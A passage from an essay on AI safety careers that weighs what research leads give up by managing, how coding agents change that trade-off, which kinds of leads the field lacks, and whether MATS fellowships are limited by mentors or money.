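Most obviously, a lead gives up research they would have done personally, spending some of that time on the team and some on the rest of the company. Nanda said that becoming a technical adviser whom decision-makers trust involves "a lot of time spent not doing research". Shah seems to do more of this than Nanda does, but one of Nanda's examples shows what takes the time. Suppose a safety team found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and wanted to turn it up in the version customers use. This would take very little extra computation, but the team would have to change code that many other people rely on and persuade them that nothing of theirs would break. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that their group now concentrates more on getting its work into production, so its leads probably have more of these conversations than they did in 2025.

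Nanda thinks such time is well spent. In his experience, large companies generally have nobody whose job is to look for missed opportunities, so a safety team can often do things that no one opposes but no one else would have started. Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is more doubtful. As Wiblin summarised her view, technical people join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, then spend most of their time on research and may lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda agreed there was some truth in this. A lead who keeps doing research therefore also gives up some chance to influence the company's decisions.

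Technical skills go stale too, and skill with AI tools probably goes stale fastest. In July 2025 Nanda said he had hardly used language models day to day until a few months earlier. He advised listeners to think of them as "not-very-competent interns", and to try again if they hadn't used one in the last six months. A lead who formed an opinion of coding tools that summer and has been too busy to revisit it will now be badly wrong about how long an experiment should take.

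People who have led teams don't all describe it as a sacrifice. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute describes the job there as a favourite so far, and is now leaving for family reasons to start a research organisation. *Finding Agency by Quitting Managing* (2025) is by an engineer outside AI safety who felt the loss more. The engineer led a Google team that grew from two people to 16, then went back to individual work. The team was doing well and the engineer was happy as a manager, but missed focusing deeply on a few things. The main effect of the switch was more control over time, and it was larger than the engineer expected.

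The Google engineer became a manager after more than ten years at the company, and so had much more technical skill to come back to than someone who starts leading at 24 would.

A lead like Nanda contributes judgement, so the most serious risk is that his judgement weakens without contact with experiments. He tells researchers to start a project with methods that give them a lot of detail, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and warns that they learn little from a single accuracy figure. A supervisor who sees a project for 90 minutes a week and doesn't read the code will mostly get that figure and the researchers' explanation of it.

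Nobody knows how quickly judgement fades. The basketball coaches in Goodall's research still benefited from having played well some 20 years earlier, but basketball changes slowly, whereas Nanda's team gave up its favourite method within about a year. Supervising also improves some kinds of judgement, so Nanda may well be getting better at judging which projects are worth starting and worse at telling whether a particular graph is the result of a bug.

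### What AI agents change

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, now do much of the work that leads used to give up. At Google DeepMind, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this process a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

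METR's findings that month show more clearly what agents can and can't take over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models are quickly improving at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may close if models keep improving this quickly.

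One could infer either that leads now lose less by giving up hands-on work, because an agent can do it instead, or that they no longer have to give it up, because it takes so little of their time. METR and Kavukcuoglu made neither inference, because they were describing the technology rather than managers' working lives.

Some first-hand accounts suggest that leads can return to hands-on work. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, knows a number of people who mostly stopped coding when they became managers and have now started again. He says they used to need two to four hours to get into a problem, but can now do something useful in half an hour, even if their skills are a few years out of date. In February Willison quoted the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new idea by putting something together clumsily or asking a student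 to run a short experiment. Now he asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer without taking up anyone else's time. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, but they describe work that a busy lead could fit in.

A lead gives up the research they would have produced, and with agents they could have produced more of it, so the argument that leads now lose less by giving up execution is flawed. If agents helped everyone equally, the choice between supervising and doing research would stay the same. But in MATS interviews in late 2025, employers said that senior engineers get far more out of these tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without questioning it. If the same is true in research, a strong researcher working alone with agents has pulled further ahead of the people they might manage. In terms of the break-even rule, they therefore give up more by managing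 full-time, although they still give up little by mentoring one evening a week.

Agents may also make good direction more valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models have improved only about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison is rough, because the periods and measures differ and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it suggests that writing code was only one of the things holding research back. Others probably include computing power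 and knowing which experiments to run.

A lead would probably do best to keep leading and use agents for small experiments, especially to check results that look suspicious. This would improve their judgement more than their output. It won't replace spending months on one problem, which is how Nanda did the work he is known for.

### Which leads are scarce?

When people in AI safety say the field is short of leads, they may mean people who set new research agendas, people managers, or mentors, who guide someone's project without being their boss. Nanda does all three, but most people who could do one of these jobs well could not do the others.

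He told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often better preparation for this than a job in industry. Doctoral students can work on whatever they want, he said, and "no one can really stop you". Some people he respects told him that being left alone for a while to find a direction is one of the best ways to learn to lead. But he also advised students to leave, as Engels did, when they get a research job they expect to go better than the PhD.

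These two pieces of advice partly conflict. The students who get good offers early are probably also the most likely to set agendas, and if they all leave to take those offers, few will get the years of freedom that Nanda recommends. He could reply that the differences between teams matter more than the difference between academia and industry, and that a student can take a year's leave of absence instead of dropping out. That is reasonable advice for a student, but it helps the field less, because an employer bases its offers on what a student would add to its team and has little reason to consider the agenda the student might have developed alone.

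MATS is trying another route with its new MATS Residency, which will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for six months to two years. They will include some who want to found a new agenda and some who want a staff research post instead of a PhD. The first residents start in early 2027, so the program has no results yet.

Employers have not been asking for many researchers who set agendas. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS did 31 interviews and sorted researchers into Connectors, who create new agendas, Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing one, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. No group of employers wanted Connectors most. Safety teams at the big AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers.

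In the newer round of 23 interviews, MATS found that demand for Iterators was still strong, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over everyday experiments. John Teichman, who did the interviews, commented that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. If so, job adverts will always understate the need for agenda-setters, because the founder has already filled that role by the time an organisation is hiring.

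The demand for managers is easier to see. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. That article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and guided the MATS interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses different evidence and finds that leadership posts mostly call for management combined with skills such as operations or strategy, and much less for research ability. That makes them a poor fit for a young person whose main strength is research.

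BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggle to find people who can "own and lead work independently". The examples include individual contributors, who can run their own projects without being responsible for anyone else's, so the finding covers more than team leads.

### Mentors or money?

Far more people are trying to enter the field than there are places. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and 1,059 got as far as applying to particular mentors. MATS made about 120 offers. It had about 100 mentors, so there were about 22 applicants and 1.2 offers per mentor.

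We can't tell from those numbers alone what limits the number of fellows. Perhaps most applicants weren't good enough, though mentors ranked some whom MATS then put on a waiting list. Perhaps mentors had no more time, or MATS could not afford more fellows.

Its recent spending suggests that money is not the main problem. The stipend for the MATS autumn 2026 programme was $5,000 a month, with $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027 MATS is offering $6,400, and up to $16,000 for computing on technical projects. In a group of 120 fellows, the extra $1,400 each would have paid the old stipend for about 33 more people, though not their housing or computing. An organisation that had plenty of willing mentors and too little money would probably have added places first. (It may also have had to pay more to attract the people it wanted.)

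Its interviews support the same conclusion. Employers told MATS that they lacked senior people who could supervise, even where they had funding, and that each supervisor could take only a few juniors before quality suffered. They therefore hired people who needed hardly any supervision, which kept promising beginners out. Some larger organisations could supervise more people but didn't have permission to hire them. MATS trains researchers and asks for donations to do it, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage of trained people. But it could have argued for donations more easily by saying that money was the limit.

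Funders have a similar shortage. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor alone, but didn't have enough people to decide who should get it. A researcher with an unusual agenda could therefore still find it hard to get funded, despite the money available.

### Would younger leads help?

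Promoting a strong researcher to full-time manager gives the field one more lead and one fewer researcher. That can be worthwhile if the team gains enough, but it is less so if the person was about to develop a new research agenda, because a lead who takes over an established team will spend much of the week on other people's projects.

Young people could help most by mentoring. Nanda told Wiblin that junior researchers can often give newcomers quite useful mentorship, and that someone who joined his team in the last six months has more time for it than he does. A young researcher can mentor one person without a title and without giving up much research. MATS has 631 alumni, and it says three-quarters of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. If one in ten alumni took on one fellow, there would be about 63 places, or half a summer cohort. Some would be poor mentors,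 but each would affect only one person for about three months.

It is much harder to know which young researchers could set an agenda. Organisations told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Either could write a brilliant fellowship paper, so an employer who offers someone a team because of one will sometimes choose badly.

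Young leads are least likely to fill the gap in senior management, because the experience it requires takes years to get. 80,000 Hours asks for people who have managed and grown teams of 30 or more, and for mid-career professionals who can coordinate humans and AI systems.

### Splitting the job

The field could also divide a lead's work among several people. MATS gives its fellows a research manager as well as a mentor. MATS (2026) told applicants that the mentor supplies the expertise, while the research manager checks in regularly, gets stalled projects moving, comments on plans, and helps with careers and publication. 80,000 Hours says that a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job. Experienced people from outside the field could therefore help without first spending years learning to do its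 research.

ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that supports research on existential risk, described how its research managers spent their time in 2023. Its figures for meetings, preparation, feedback and informal conversation add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week for each fellow, which would be 12 to 36 hours for eight fellows. Nanda spends six hours a week meeting his eight scholars, and he can probably manage with so little partly because other people at MATS do the rest. A young lead who copied his schedule without that support would leave much of the job undone.

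Research expertise is still necessary when the role is split. In ERA's anonymous survey, most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with mentors than with research managers. Some also disliked how junior the managers were, and ERA connected this with a feeling that parts of the programme could have been more professional (for example, some urgent messages came at the last minute). A research manager can free up a mentor's time, but a programme with no good mentors would gain little by hiring more managers.

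The split does create a job in which young researchers can find out whether they like managing. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by a researcher who managed six groups on the MARS fellowship programme, argues that someone without a full-time post may gain more from about three months as a research manager than from spending that time on their own research. The author was considering becoming a research manager permanently, so may be more enthusiastic than most. But the contract ends after three months, so a researcher who hates managing can go back to research without resigning from a team.
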